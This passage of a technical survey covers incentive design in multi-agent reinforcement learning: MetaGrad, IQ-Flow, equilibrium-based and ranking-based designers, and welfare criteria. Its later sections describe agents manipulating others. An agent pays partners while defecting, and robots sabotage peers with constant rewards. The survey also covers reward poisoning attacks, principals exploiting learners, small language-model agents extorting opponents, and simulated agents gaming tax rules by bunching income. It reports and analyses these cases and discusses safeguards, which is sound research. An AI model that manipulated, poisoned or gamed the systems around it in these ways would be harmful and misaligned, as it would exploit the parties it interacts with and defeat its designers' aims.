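The one-step planner predicts how players will learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, instead let a central designer measure the effect afterwards, with the same kind of gradient as LIO. Their method, MetaGrad, treats incentive design as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_\eta\ J^{\text{ID}}(\eta;\hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta^i = \arg\max_{\theta^i} J^i(\theta;\eta)\ \text{ for every agent } i$$

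At the upper level, the designer chooses the parameters $\eta$ of its incentive function to maximise $J^{\text{ID}}$, which is social welfare minus the cost of the incentives. At the lower level, each agent learns the policy that maximises its own return $J^i$ under those incentives.

An exact solution would require training the agents to convergence after every small change in $\eta$. MetaGrad instead updates the agents and $\eta$ together. As in LIO, the agents learn from one episode and then play another, and the designer differentiates through their updates to compute how to change $\eta$. The second episode is also the training data for the agents' next update.

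The method is model-free, meaning the designer doesn't need equations for how the environment changes. It estimates the gradient from play with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. But the designer needs access to the agents' parameters and gradients, or to copies of the agents estimated from their behaviour.

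Yang and colleagues first tested MetaGrad in Escape Room, where the designer could add between 0 and 2 to an agent's reward for each type of action. With five players and two needed at the lever, the highest social welfare is 3 × 10 − 2 = 28. The designer must give each lever-puller slightly more than 1, which leaves it a net total of just under 26, and MetaGrad came close to this. With ten players and five at the lever, it reached about 40, also near the optimum. In a two-player version, the designer learned to give just over 1 to the agent at the lever and nothing to the one at the door.

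A designer trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, for comparison, faced the same problem as an agent with a gift action, because an incentive has no effect on welfare until the agents have learned from it. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the method's settings. Baumann and colleagues' planner, which was designed for matrix games, learned more slowly than MetaGrad in the two-player version and became unstable.

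In Cleanup with two agents on the 7×7 map, MetaGrad led one agent to clean and the other to harvest. The designer saw the whole map and, like LIO's givers, received a signal showing which agents had fired the cleaning beam. With the ordinary designer, the agents cleaned only occasionally and then competed for the apples.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

Yang and colleagues also applied MetaGrad to Gather-Trade-Build, a larger simulation in which agents of different skill collect resources, trade them and build houses for coins. The simulation tests whether the method can handle an indirect incentive, though it may not be a social dilemma. The designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the agents, so the scheme funds itself.

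The designer's goal was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, so a tax that cuts output by 10 per cent but raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 is an improvement. In four runs per method, MetaGrad scored higher than the ordinary learning designer and a fixed schedule based on US federal taxes. Its taxes led to less equality than the US schedule but more trade and building. The less skilled agents still earned more than under the US schedule, because they gained from the extra trade.

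The advantage over the ordinary designer was smaller than in Escape Room and Cleanup. Agents in this economy can earn something under any tax rate, so even an ordinary designer always gets some feedback. In Escape Room, incentives that are too small leave the agents at the start or at a closed door, so the designer learns little.

MetaGrad was less reliable when the agents had first trained without taxes. Performance dropped abruptly in one of four runs after about 150,000 episodes. In another analysis, the designer learned early to raise its score by taxing skilled agents heavily. By episode 1,300, incomes after redistribution were almost equal. The skilled agents then learned to work less, and output fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900 before the designer found better taxes. This fits the method's short horizon. The designer differentiates through only one policy update, which captures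 the immediate rise in equality but not the full loss of output that follows.

Yang and colleagues say that the designer doesn't observe agents' skills or utility functions. But to differentiate through the agents' learning, MetaGrad replicates the calculation that turns a tax into an agent's reward. That calculation includes how much the agent values an extra coin, which a real tax authority could not look up.

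### Changing the game instead of following the learners

IQ-Flow, the method of Guresti and colleagues, doesn't need to know how the agents learn. Instead of asking how an incentive will change an agent's next update, it asks which action would be best under different rewards. The designer stores past play and uses it to estimate three values for each agent's possible actions:

- the group's future reward if the agents act cooperatively
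- the agent's own future extrinsic reward
- the agent's own future reward including incentives.

These estimates require a form of offline learning, because the agents may never have followed a good cooperative policy. IQ-Flow uses Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of nearly the best behaviour in a data set without having to try new actions. It then compares the best action for the group with the best action for an agent that receives the incentives:

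$$a^i_{\text{coop}} = \arg\max_{a} Q^i_{\text{coop}}(s, a^{-i}, a), \qquad a^i_{\text{ind}} = \arg\max_{a} Q^i_{\text{ind}}(s, a^{-i}, a)$$

Here $a^{-i}$ is what the other agents did. If the two actions differ, the designer changes the incentives to make $a^i_{\text{coop}}$ more attractive to the agent. To find this change, the designer differentiates through an update of its own value estimates, not through the agent's learning. If the actions match, the designer makes no such change.

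In one round of the standard matrix, cooperation is always better for the group, but a selfish player gains 1 by defecting. IQ-Flow raises the bonus for cooperating until it exceeds 1 and then stops, because cooperation is now better for both the player and the group. In the convergence proof for LIO, by contrast, the payment keeps growing.

Holding the other agents' actions fixed can hide a coordination problem. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, for example, players might earn 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −6 for hunting alone. When both forage, one player switching to hunting lowers their total from 2 to −5. IQ-Flow would therefore treat foraging as the cooperative action and detect no dilemma, although both players would do better if they hunted together. Guresti and colleagues tested a milder Stag Hunt, in which a lone hunter raises the total from 2 to 3. IQ-Flow removed the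 dilemma in that game, as well as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

They also compared IQ-Flow with MetaGrad. In five-player Escape Room, both reached the maximum welfare of 28, but IQ-Flow got there faster. With ten players, IQ-Flow reached the maximum of 45, while their version of MetaGrad did no better than agents without incentives. They say they could not replicate the earlier MetaGrad result, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the method and how much from the implementation.

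In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on a common reward, and MetaGrad came close. Unlike IQ-Flow, MetaGrad also gave the harvester rewards it didn't need. But IQ-Flow's results varied widely late in training, when the agents' policies had drifted away from what the mechanism had learned. Guresti and colleagues therefore reset the agents every 1,000 episodes and sampled the results between resets, so that the scores excluded the time agents needed to relearn the game. This procedure helps IQ-Flow considerably, although the method is meant to work with agents it doesn't control.

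In the most useful test, Guresti and colleagues trained IQ-Flow in Cleanup, froze its incentive function and gave it to new agents. These agents learned much faster and reached a higher return than agents with a common reward, which had been the supposed upper limit for this game. Targeted incentives seem to give each agent a clearer signal than a common reward, which mixes an agent's own contribution with everything its partner does.

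This also suggests that learned incentives can work as fixed rules, which LIO's incentives did not do reliably in a later test by the same researchers. However, the new agents used the same learning method on the same small map. A more informative test would freeze the mechanism and then change the number of agents or how they learn.

### Designing for the equilibrium

MetaGrad follows agents through one update at a time, so it can choose poor incentives if the agents later learn something different. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) skips the learning process and calculates where the players should end up. One neural network takes a description of a problem and outputs the incentives, which define a new game. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts an equilibrium of that game. The designer measures the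 outcome at this equilibrium and backpropagates through the second network to improve the first.

Ordinary Nash equilibria are awkward for this purpose because a game can have several, and a small change in the payoffs can make one disappear. Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player and none can gain by doing something else. They also use coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing its recommendation. The network picks the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly. This choice is unique, and with a small tolerance for deviations it has a usable gradient for almost all payoffs.

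A single network can then handle a whole class of games without fresh training for each. Thoma and colleagues trained it on two-player games with between two and 16 actions per player, and tested three tasks:

- In contract design, a principal sees only the outcome and pays the players according to it. In one example, a father can see whether his children have set up a Christmas tree, but not which of them helped.
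- In machine scheduling, players choose machines for their jobs, and taxes should reduce the time that the busiest machine needs.
- In the inverse problem, the network has to create a game with a given equilibrium.

They evaluated the incentives twice, first at the equilibrium that the second network predicted and then at one from an exact solver.

| Average result | Correlated, predicted | Correlated, exact | Coarse, predicted | Coarse, exact |
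|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for the principal (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Change in machine time (lower is better) | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.211 | −0.050 |
| Distance from target equilibrium (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The results were better than no intervention on average, but much weaker under the exact solver. With correlated equilibria, the contracts left the principal worse off than offering nothing in 48 per cent of games. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network has learned to exploit errors in the second. They found better contracts nearby with a local search, which raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29. They propose to keep training the second network on the games that the first one creates.

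These games are all one-shot, and the computation grows with the number of joint actions. Five players with 16 actions each have more than a million joint actions. Extending the method to Cleanup would require a much more compact description of the game. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) continues the other approach. It proposes a two-level method for independent agents and analyzes when it converges.

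### Rewards learned from ranked episodes

A designer may find it easier to judge an outcome than to say which actions deserve a reward. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) rank whole episodes and infer a reward function from the ranking. They want a group to be resilient, meaning that it keeps doing well after a disruption.

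They began with two agents acting at random in a small version of Harvest, with 16 apples on an 8×8 grid. Each of 500 episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and a disruption removed apples halfway through. They scored each episode against undisturbed play on four measures: how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how unequal consumption was, and how long agents waited between apples. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very poor result lowers it sharply.

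Next, they looked for a reward function $R(s)$ that adds up to more in the more resilient episodes. The version they chose minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \max\left(0,\ m_{ij} - (\hat R_i - \hat R_j)\right)$$

The sum covers pairs in which episode $i$ ranks above episode $j$. $\hat R_i$ is the total of $R(s)$ over the states in episode $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is the margin by which $\hat R_i$ should exceed $\hat R_j$. New agents then learned from this shared reward plus their own reward for eating apples.

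The best of 27 versions used six hand-picked features, including the number of apples left and how many were near each agent. Versions that learned directly from the full state did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few. Some other versions scored high on resilience because their agents hardly ate anything.

Agents with the chosen reward ate the last apple in only 13.2 per cent of 500 test episodes with three new disruptions. They also ate more in total than random agents, selfish PPO agents, or agents trained with QMIX, a method for cooperative teams. Their resilience score was significantly better than that of the random and selfish agents, but not significantly better than that of the QMIX agents.

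A larger test used four agents and three trees that disappeared for good when stripped:

| | Last apple eaten | Mean apples eaten | Mean episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and individual reward | 6 of 50 | 22.9 | 1,923 |
| Individual reward only | 25 of 50 | 16.7 | 1,450 |
| Random agents | 50 of 50 | 14.5 | 760 |

In this test, the gain in resilience over selfish PPO agents was not significant, but episodes lasted longer and agents ate more. The tests show that the learned reward helps, but they don't compare it with other incentive schemes, such as reward exchange. All agents receive the same learned reward, so an agent that strips a tree loses no more of it than a neighbour that holds back.

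### What the designer sees and whose welfare it counts

A designer with less information about how agents learn tends to need more information about the game. IQ-Flow doesn't use the agents' parameters, but it needs every agent's actions and extrinsic rewards. Thoma and colleagues' method needs the complete payoffs. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues assume that the designer sees the full state and knows when a disruption starts. If agents have different owners, any of this information could be private.

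*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) requires less detailed observation. Its planner announces incentives at the start of each season, observes a noisy record of what happens and revises the incentives for the next season. But the method assumes that the game has a particular mathematical form and that the agents play an equilibrium every season, which agents that are still learning might not do.

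Agents can adapt more easily to a rule they can read. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a learned planner allocates a shared resource across a network. The researchers then turn its policy into simple rules based on how much of the resource remains and how many connections an agent has. An agent's owner could inspect such rules before letting the agent take part, which is hardly possible with a neural network.

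The designer also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, from egalitarian welfare, the reward of the worst-off agent. In two-player Escape Room, when one player pulls the lever to open the door, that player gets −1 and the other gets 10. A utilitarian designer prefers this to both players staying put, because the total is 9 instead of 0. An egalitarian designer that counts only extrinsic rewards prefers that both stay put, because the worst-off player then gets 0 instead of −1. If the egalitarian designer also counts a bonus of 1.1 for pulling the lever, the worst-off player gets 0.1 when the door opens, so both designers prefer opening it.

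## Manipulation through the incentive channel

Unlike a designer that counts everyone's welfare, a peer sends incentives to raise its own reward, so it might have reason to exploit the agents that receive them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in LIO and leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function. One of their experiments shows how an agent could misuse it.

### Paying a partner while defecting

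In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an LIO agent was paired with a plain learner that could receive incentives but not give them. The LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. The pair's joint reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for two LIO agents.

The LIO agent learns to exploit its partner, although LIO was not designed for this. Its incentive function learns to reward the partner for cooperating because that cooperation is worth 2 to the LIO agent, while its policy learns to defect because no other agent rewards the LIO agent for cooperating.

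Whether the partner is better or worse off depends on the payment. Suppose it is 1.1, just enough to make cooperating the better choice.

| | LIO agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −2 | −2 |
| Partner cooperates for a real payment | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Partner cooperates for a training signal | 0 | −3 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 |

If the payment is real money, the giver loses it and the partner's owner can spend it. Both then do better than under mutual defection, the giver by 0.9 and the partner by 0.1, so this is a trade, though an unequal one. If the payment is only a number in the partner's learning algorithm, the giver gains 2 and the partner loses 1. This is manipulation, because the giver has steered the partner towards behaviour that harms it.

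In both cases, the partner's learning algorithm adds the payment to the extrinsic reward and learns from −1.9. The cases differ in whether the owner values the payment, and the algorithm has no information about that. The experiment was closer to manipulation, since payments in this game do not reduce the giver's reward.

Actually deducting incentives from the giver's reward would also change what is best for the giver. If it defected while rewarding the other agent for cooperating, it would get −1.1, slightly less than the −1 it gets when both cooperate. Without the deduction it gets 0, so it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation.

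### Robots that abuse the channel

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when one agent in a group of LIO agents deliberately abuses the scheme. The agents were simulated robots playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and three versions of Escape Room, with ten runs per environment.

In one test, an agent ignored all incoming incentives but kept sending its own. It consistently earned more than the others, which in Escape Room means that it left through the door while others pulled the lever. The group also learned faster. It reached the highest total reward after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two players and one needed at the lever, and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four players and two needed. LIO agents normally have to settle who goes to the lever while each rewards the others for doing it. An agent that ignores incentives never takes that role, so the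 group probably settles who does sooner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same behaviour benefited only the agent that ignored the payments. The best joint outcome requires both players to cooperate, and this agent had no reason to, just like the LIO agent whose partner could not pay.

In another test, an agent in Escape Room sent the others a reward of 50 whatever they did, which is five times the reward for leaving through the door. The group sometimes completed the task during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were still exploring, but its success rate then dropped sharply.

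### Why a constant reward can stop cooperation

Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that a reward of 50 swamps all the others, so an agent's total reward hardly changes with its behaviour and its policy gradient is zero. This explanation seems incomplete. If an agent receives a constant $C$ at every step, its objective becomes, ignoring discounting,

$$J_C(\theta) = J(\theta) + C\,\mathbb{E}[L]$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the objective without the false reward and $L$ is the number of steps in the episode. If every episode has the same length, the added term doesn't depend on the policy. The true gradient is then the same as before, however large $C$ is. A large constant can make estimates of the gradient noisier, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

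In Escape Room, episode length depends on the policy because the episode ends when an agent leaves through the door. In the two-player version under the original rules, an episode lasts at most five steps. If the recipient pulls the lever at once and the other player leaves, the recipient gets −1 + 50 = 49. If the recipient stays at the start for all five steps, it gets 250. The false reward therefore gives the recipient an incentive to prolong the episode.

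This would also explain the timing better. Success fell once exploration faded, as it would if the agents had learned to delay. With a gradient of zero, they would have kept their initial, nearly random policies and continued to open the door by chance. But this is an inference from the rules of the game, and Nikkhoo and colleagues did not measure it. A direct test would be to send the same false reward in a version of Escape Room that always lasts five steps.

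In the two-player game, the sender of the false reward also loses, because it never gets through the door. It would do better to send the reward of 50 only when its partner pulls the lever. The constant reward is therefore sabotage, whereas the LIO agent that rewarded its partner while defecting gained from doing so.

### Incentives as reward poisoning

Yang and colleagues suggest connecting their work with research on reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing its task. In LIO, the interference would come from another agent, and the recipient could not block it. Such interference is closer to reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters the rewards a learner sees to make the learner adopt a policy the attacker chose.

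Researchers who study poisoning examine how much the attacker has to change the rewards. The attacker changes them least by lowering the rewards for everything except the desired behaviour. Suppose a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects in 30 of 1,000 rounds before it settles on cooperation. Adding 1.1 to the reward for each of the 970 rounds of cooperation would take a total change of 1,067, while subtracting 1.1 for each defection would take only 33.

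Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an attacker who can alter rewards without limit can make any efficient learner follow any policy, even without knowing the environment beforehand. The total change in reward grows only with roughly the square root of the number of episodes. The incentive functions in the LIO experiments could not impose fines, so they could only steer a learner by adding reward, which takes a larger total change. MATE's replies and false reports in DRIVE can both lower a recipient's reward.

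If the attacker's power is limited, some environments resist poisoning. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for linear environments, in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The test looks for altered rewards that satisfy

$$Q^\dagger(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \geq Q^\dagger(s,a) + \epsilon$$

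for every other action $a$ in every state that the attacker's policy $\pi^\dagger$ visits. $Q^\dagger$ is the learner's future reward under the altered rewards. The rewards for following $\pi^\dagger$ have to stay as they were, so that the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies. The altered weights also have a size limit.

If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive, the cost of a successful attack grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the cost is proportional to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no special defences. Shared features help explain this, because an attacker cannot make one action look worse than another that has identical features.

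Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also built linear approximations of standard deep reinforcement learning tasks. Their test correctly predicted which of these approximations were easy to attack, but it gives no guarantee for the original tasks. The test also covers one learner in an environment with fixed rules. In a social dilemma, other agents keep changing their behaviour, so the result may not apply there.

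### Payments that stop too soon

Real payments don't always protect a recipient either. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room with a single payer, an LIO agent that could only use the door paid a plain learner that could only pull the lever. The LIO agent earned close to the maximum, while the recipient averaged between −1 and 0 even with the payments included, less than the 0 it would have earned by doing nothing. As in the three-player game, payments could fall below 1 once the recipient favoured the lever and rarely explored.

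Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, analyse a similar case in which the payments are real money. A principal pays a worker a share of each success, and a success is worth 1 to the principal. In their example, the worker has three options:

| | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

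If the principal never changes its offer, it can earn at most 1/3 per round. One way to earn about that much is to pay slightly over 2/3 for each success, which leaves the worker with about 1/6 per round for full effort.

The worker is a mean-based learner, meaning it mostly chooses whichever option would have earned the most over all past rounds. The principal can exploit this by offering slightly over 2/3 for the first half of the $T$ rounds and nothing for the second half. When the payments stop, full effort and some effort each have a cumulative score of about $T/12$, and no effort has a score of zero. From then on, full effort loses 1/2 per round and some effort only 1/6, so the worker switches to some effort. The score for some effort takes the whole second half to fall to zero, so the worker keeps working without pay until the end.

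The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, for an average of 5/12. The worker ends up with about zero because its losses in the second half cancel its earlier earnings.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, among contracts that pay a share of the outcome, paying a fixed share for a time and then nothing is always an optimal strategy against such a learner. In some settings, both the payer and the worker do much better this way than under the best fixed contract.

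A worker can protect itself by using a more careful learning rule with "no swap regret". This means that the worker could not have gained noticeably by replacing one option with another in every round where it chose the first. The principal then cannot do better than with the best fixed contract.

Not knowing when the relationship will end also limits the principal's advantage. In the example, if the game continued well beyond round $T$, the score for some effort would fall below zero and the worker would stop working. The principal therefore has to time the end of the payments correctly. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the principal's possible advantage shrinks as the range of possible end dates widens.

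### Extortion through ordinary moves

An agent can also exploit a learner without a payment channel by using its own cooperation as the reward. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an extortion strategy responds to the partner's moves in a way that forces the two players' average rewards to satisfy

$$r_1 - P = \chi\,(r_2 - P)$$

where $P$ is the reward for mutual defection and $\chi$ is greater than 1. As *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) explains, the partner still does best by cooperating, although the extortioner benefits more. In the standard matrix with $\chi = 3$, a partner that always cooperates gets about −1.57 and the extortioner about −0.71. The partner gains 0.43 over mutual defection and the extortioner gains three times as much, so this too resembles a lopsided trade.

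Learning agents can discover such strategies on their own. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents trained to take a partner's learning into account extorted unfair cooperation from learners without this training. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found similar policies in the Coin Game.

A shaping agent can also leave its partner worse off than under mutual defection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. The opponent updated its policy after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after every five episodes, so it could learn from how the opponent's policy changed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10. When neither agent shaped the other, both defected and earned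 1.00.

The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Like the principal that stops paying, it withdrew the reward after the opponent had learned to cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's most rewarding outcome, the same method helped the opponent, which earned 2.86.

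Agents that can shape others in return may be partly protected from manipulation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that adapt to a partner within a single 100-round game. When they froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. This resembles LIO, where an agent exploits a partner that cannot give rewards but cooperates with one that can.

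This protection depends on how the agents train. In the main experiment, agents played half their games with another learner and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, and they learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting on each other. With either change, agents no longer had to work out a partner's strategy during play, so they had less reason to develop the adaptability that lets others shape their behavior.

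### Safeguards for recipients

LIO recipients must accept every incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent could accept only some, depending on how the others behave. The closest test is in PIMbot, where an agent that ignored all incentives did very well for itself. But if both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma ignored all incentives, they would return to mutual defection. A recipient could instead accept incentives only when the giver also cooperates, so that a giver could not use them to get cooperation while defecting. The LIO and PIMbot experiments did not test this rule.

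A recipient can refuse an incentive only if it sees the incentive separately from its extrinsic reward. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defence for a learner that sees only the total. The defence assumes that the attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to make its chosen policy best by a small margin. The learner looks for alternatives that trail the best policy by exactly that margin, since an attacker may have lowered their rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over all the true rewards that would fit this pattern.

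In a four-state example, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defence's policy scored 0.03, and the best policy scored 0.34. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment of 1.1 makes cooperation better by 0.1. A learner that was suspicious of a margin this size would cooperate half the time, and would average −2.5 instead of −3 against a defector that sends only a training signal. But a giver that pays real money also has reason to pay as little as possible, so the learner would distrust an honest offer too.

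A cap on incentives stops the false reward of 50 but not the payment of 1.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment has to exceed 1 to make the recipient cooperate, whether the giver intends to cooperate or defect, so a cap that prevents the exploitation also prevents the useful incentive. Low caps may not stop sabotage either. In two-player Escape Room, a recipient that collects a constant reward of 2 for five steps gets 10, while one that pulls the lever at once gets only −1 + 2 = 1.

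Limiting the recipient's total reward to the game's normal range is more selective. Rangi and colleagues prove that, with this limit, an attacker that alters rewards only for unwanted actions cannot always succeed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperating against a defector already gives the lowest possible reward, −3, so no fine can make defecting worse. Cooperating against a cooperator gives −1, and a fine can lower the reward for defecting below that. A giver could therefore fine its partner into cooperating only if the giver also cooperated. But the limit doesn't prevent a defecting giver from paying its partner 1.1 to cooperate, because −3 + 1.1 is still within the normal range.

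If each incentive were deducted from the giver's own reward, sending a false reward of 50 for five steps would reduce the giver's reward by 250 per recipient, far more than it could earn in Escape Room. This should deter an agent that maximizes its own reward, but not one whose objective is to make the group fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that gives away 1.1 still does better than under mutual defection. The deduction also doesn't help a recipient whose owner cannot use what it receives, and the worker in the example by Guruganesh and colleagues ended up with about zero even though the principal paid for everything it offered.

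Spare agents can make a group less dependent on any one member. In further PIMbot tests, one agent either refused to move or tried to minimise its own reward. When the task needed two of the four players at the lever, the other three agents still reached the highest total reward. When it needed three, every agent had a role and the group never succeeded. Nikkhoo and colleagues tested spare agents only against these uncooperative policies. Spare agents might not help against a false reward, which an attacker can send to every other agent at once.

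Nikkhoo and colleagues also suggest that agents should keep exploring regardless of the incentive scheme. This could have helped the recipient in the Escape Room with fixed roles learn that the payments no longer covered its loss. They also propose a central unit that manages the agents' policies and the rewards they exchange, but they tested neither idea. A central unit could easily detect a reward of 50 that never varies with behaviour. To detect a defector that pays 1.1, it would also need information on what each agent earns from the game and whether the payment has any value to the recipient. If it also set the rewards, recipients could try to exploit its rules.

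## Recipients that game the designer's rules

A recipient games an incentive when it gets the reward or avoids the penalty without doing what the incentive was meant to encourage, even if it breaks no rules. In one of the clearest examples, agents in a simulated economy learned to lower their taxes by changing when they earned their income.

### Shifting income between tax periods

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, introduced the economy of gatherers and house builders that Yang and colleagues later used to test MetaGrad. It has four agents. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Each agent tries to maximise

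$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the number of coins it has, $L$ is the labour it has done, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The least skilled agents learned to sell wood and stone, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

An episode has ten tax periods of 100 steps each. A planner sets tax rates at the start of each period and collects the taxes at the end. As in the MetaGrad tests, it shares the revenue equally and tries to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It observes what agents own and trade, but not how skilled they are. The planner learns by reinforcement learning while the agents learn to respond. High taxes early in training can discourage agents from working at all, so Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes and then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

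Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) extended this work in a journal paper, also called *The AI Economist*. Their planner learned tax rates that were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest just below and just above that range. An agent could therefore pay less tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next.

A simpler schedule shows why. Suppose an agent earns 200 coins over two periods, and one rate applies to the first 100 coins in each period and another to the rest. Its total tax is then:

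| | 100 coins in each period | 200 in one period, 0 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Falling rates (50%, then 20%)** | 100 | 70 |
| **Rising rates (20%, then 50%)** | 40 | 70 |

When tax rates fall as income rises, the agent saves 30 coins by bunching its income. A quarter of that would have come back to it as its share of the revenue, so its net gain is 22.5 coins. The other three agents lose 7.5 each. When rates rise with income, as in a progressive tax, bunching costs the agent an extra 30 coins, so it does better by spreading its income evenly.

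Zheng and colleagues saw the agents shift income between tax periods under the learned schedule and under the Saez tax, but not under a progressive schedule based on US federal rates. The Saez tax is a formula from economic theory that sets rates according to the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In this economy, its rates mostly fell as income rose. The agents couldn't hide income, but they could choose when to earn it. Income is the change in an agent's coins over a period, so an agent could, for example, buy materials in one period and build in the next.

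The learned policy did well even though agents gamed it. In the 2020 version, productivity multiplied by equality was 16 per cent higher than under the Saez tax. In the 2022 version, on the main map, it was 12 per cent higher with four agents and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. The learned policy lost more revenue as agents shifted more income, but it still collected the most overall.

A progressive schedule would close this loophole, but higher taxes on large incomes can also hurt low earners. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were below that bracket. A planner that aims to improve welfare may therefore do better to allow some gaming.

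In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested one learned tax schedule on people, who played for real money in a version of the game without trading. The schedule scored about the same as the Saez tax when productivity was multiplied by equality, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer participants. But people often blocked one another's access to resources, which the trained agents had not learned to do. So even if a schedule copes with the strategies of trained agents, people may use different ones.

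### Imitating someone who gets a better offer

All agents in this economy face the same tax schedule. If a designer tailors its offers to each recipient, a recipient can also gain by posing as someone who would get a better offer. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a regulator that subsidises a sustainable choice, such as cycling instead of driving. The regulator offers larger subsidies to people less inclined to make that choice. It infers each person's type from past choices, so a keen cyclist who wants a driver's subsidy has to behave like a driver.

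Suppose a commuter values a day of cycling at 2 more than a day of driving and cycles on 90 per cent of days. Drivers cycle on 40 per cent of days, and only they receive a subsidy for each day they cycle. For simplicity, assume that the subsidy doesn't change how often anyone cycles. To imitate a driver, the commuter must give up cycling on half of all days, and so loses 1 per day on average. Once the regulator takes them for a driver, a subsidy of 1 brings in only 0.4 per day, which is less than the loss. A subsidy of 3 brings in 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2 per day.

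If the regulator believed what people reported, the commuter could claim to be a driver and still cycle on 90 per cent of days. A subsidy of 1 would then bring in 0.9 per day at no cost. Araldo and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated designers' vulnerability by assuming this kind of reporting. DRIVE has the same weakness, since a defector can send a false number without changing its other behaviour.

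In general, the advantage of imitation is the gain from better offers minus the cost of acting against one's own preferences. The gain is small at first, because the regulator needs time to be misled. Araldo and colleagues prove that imitation cannot pay in any round $t$ for which

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C_{\min}}{R}\right)^2$$

$C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost of imitation per round under any offer. $R$ is the difference between the imitator's expected earnings under the best and worst offers. $D$ measures how strongly one round of choices distinguishes the two types, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

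In the example, $C_{\min}$ is 1 and $D$ is about 0.55. With a subsidy of 3, $R$ is 1.2 and the guarantee covers only the first three rounds. With a subsidy of 1, $R$ is 0.4 and the guarantee covers the first 23 rounds, although imitation would never be worthwhile because the gain cannot exceed 0.4. The condition is stricter than necessary, but it does not protect against a patient imitator when the subsidy is large.

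Araldo and colleagues also argue that an imitator gains less when types are hard to tell apart, because it then has less influence on the regulator's estimate. But if the types are hard to tell apart because they behave alike, an imitator also gives up less by imitating, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily deter it.

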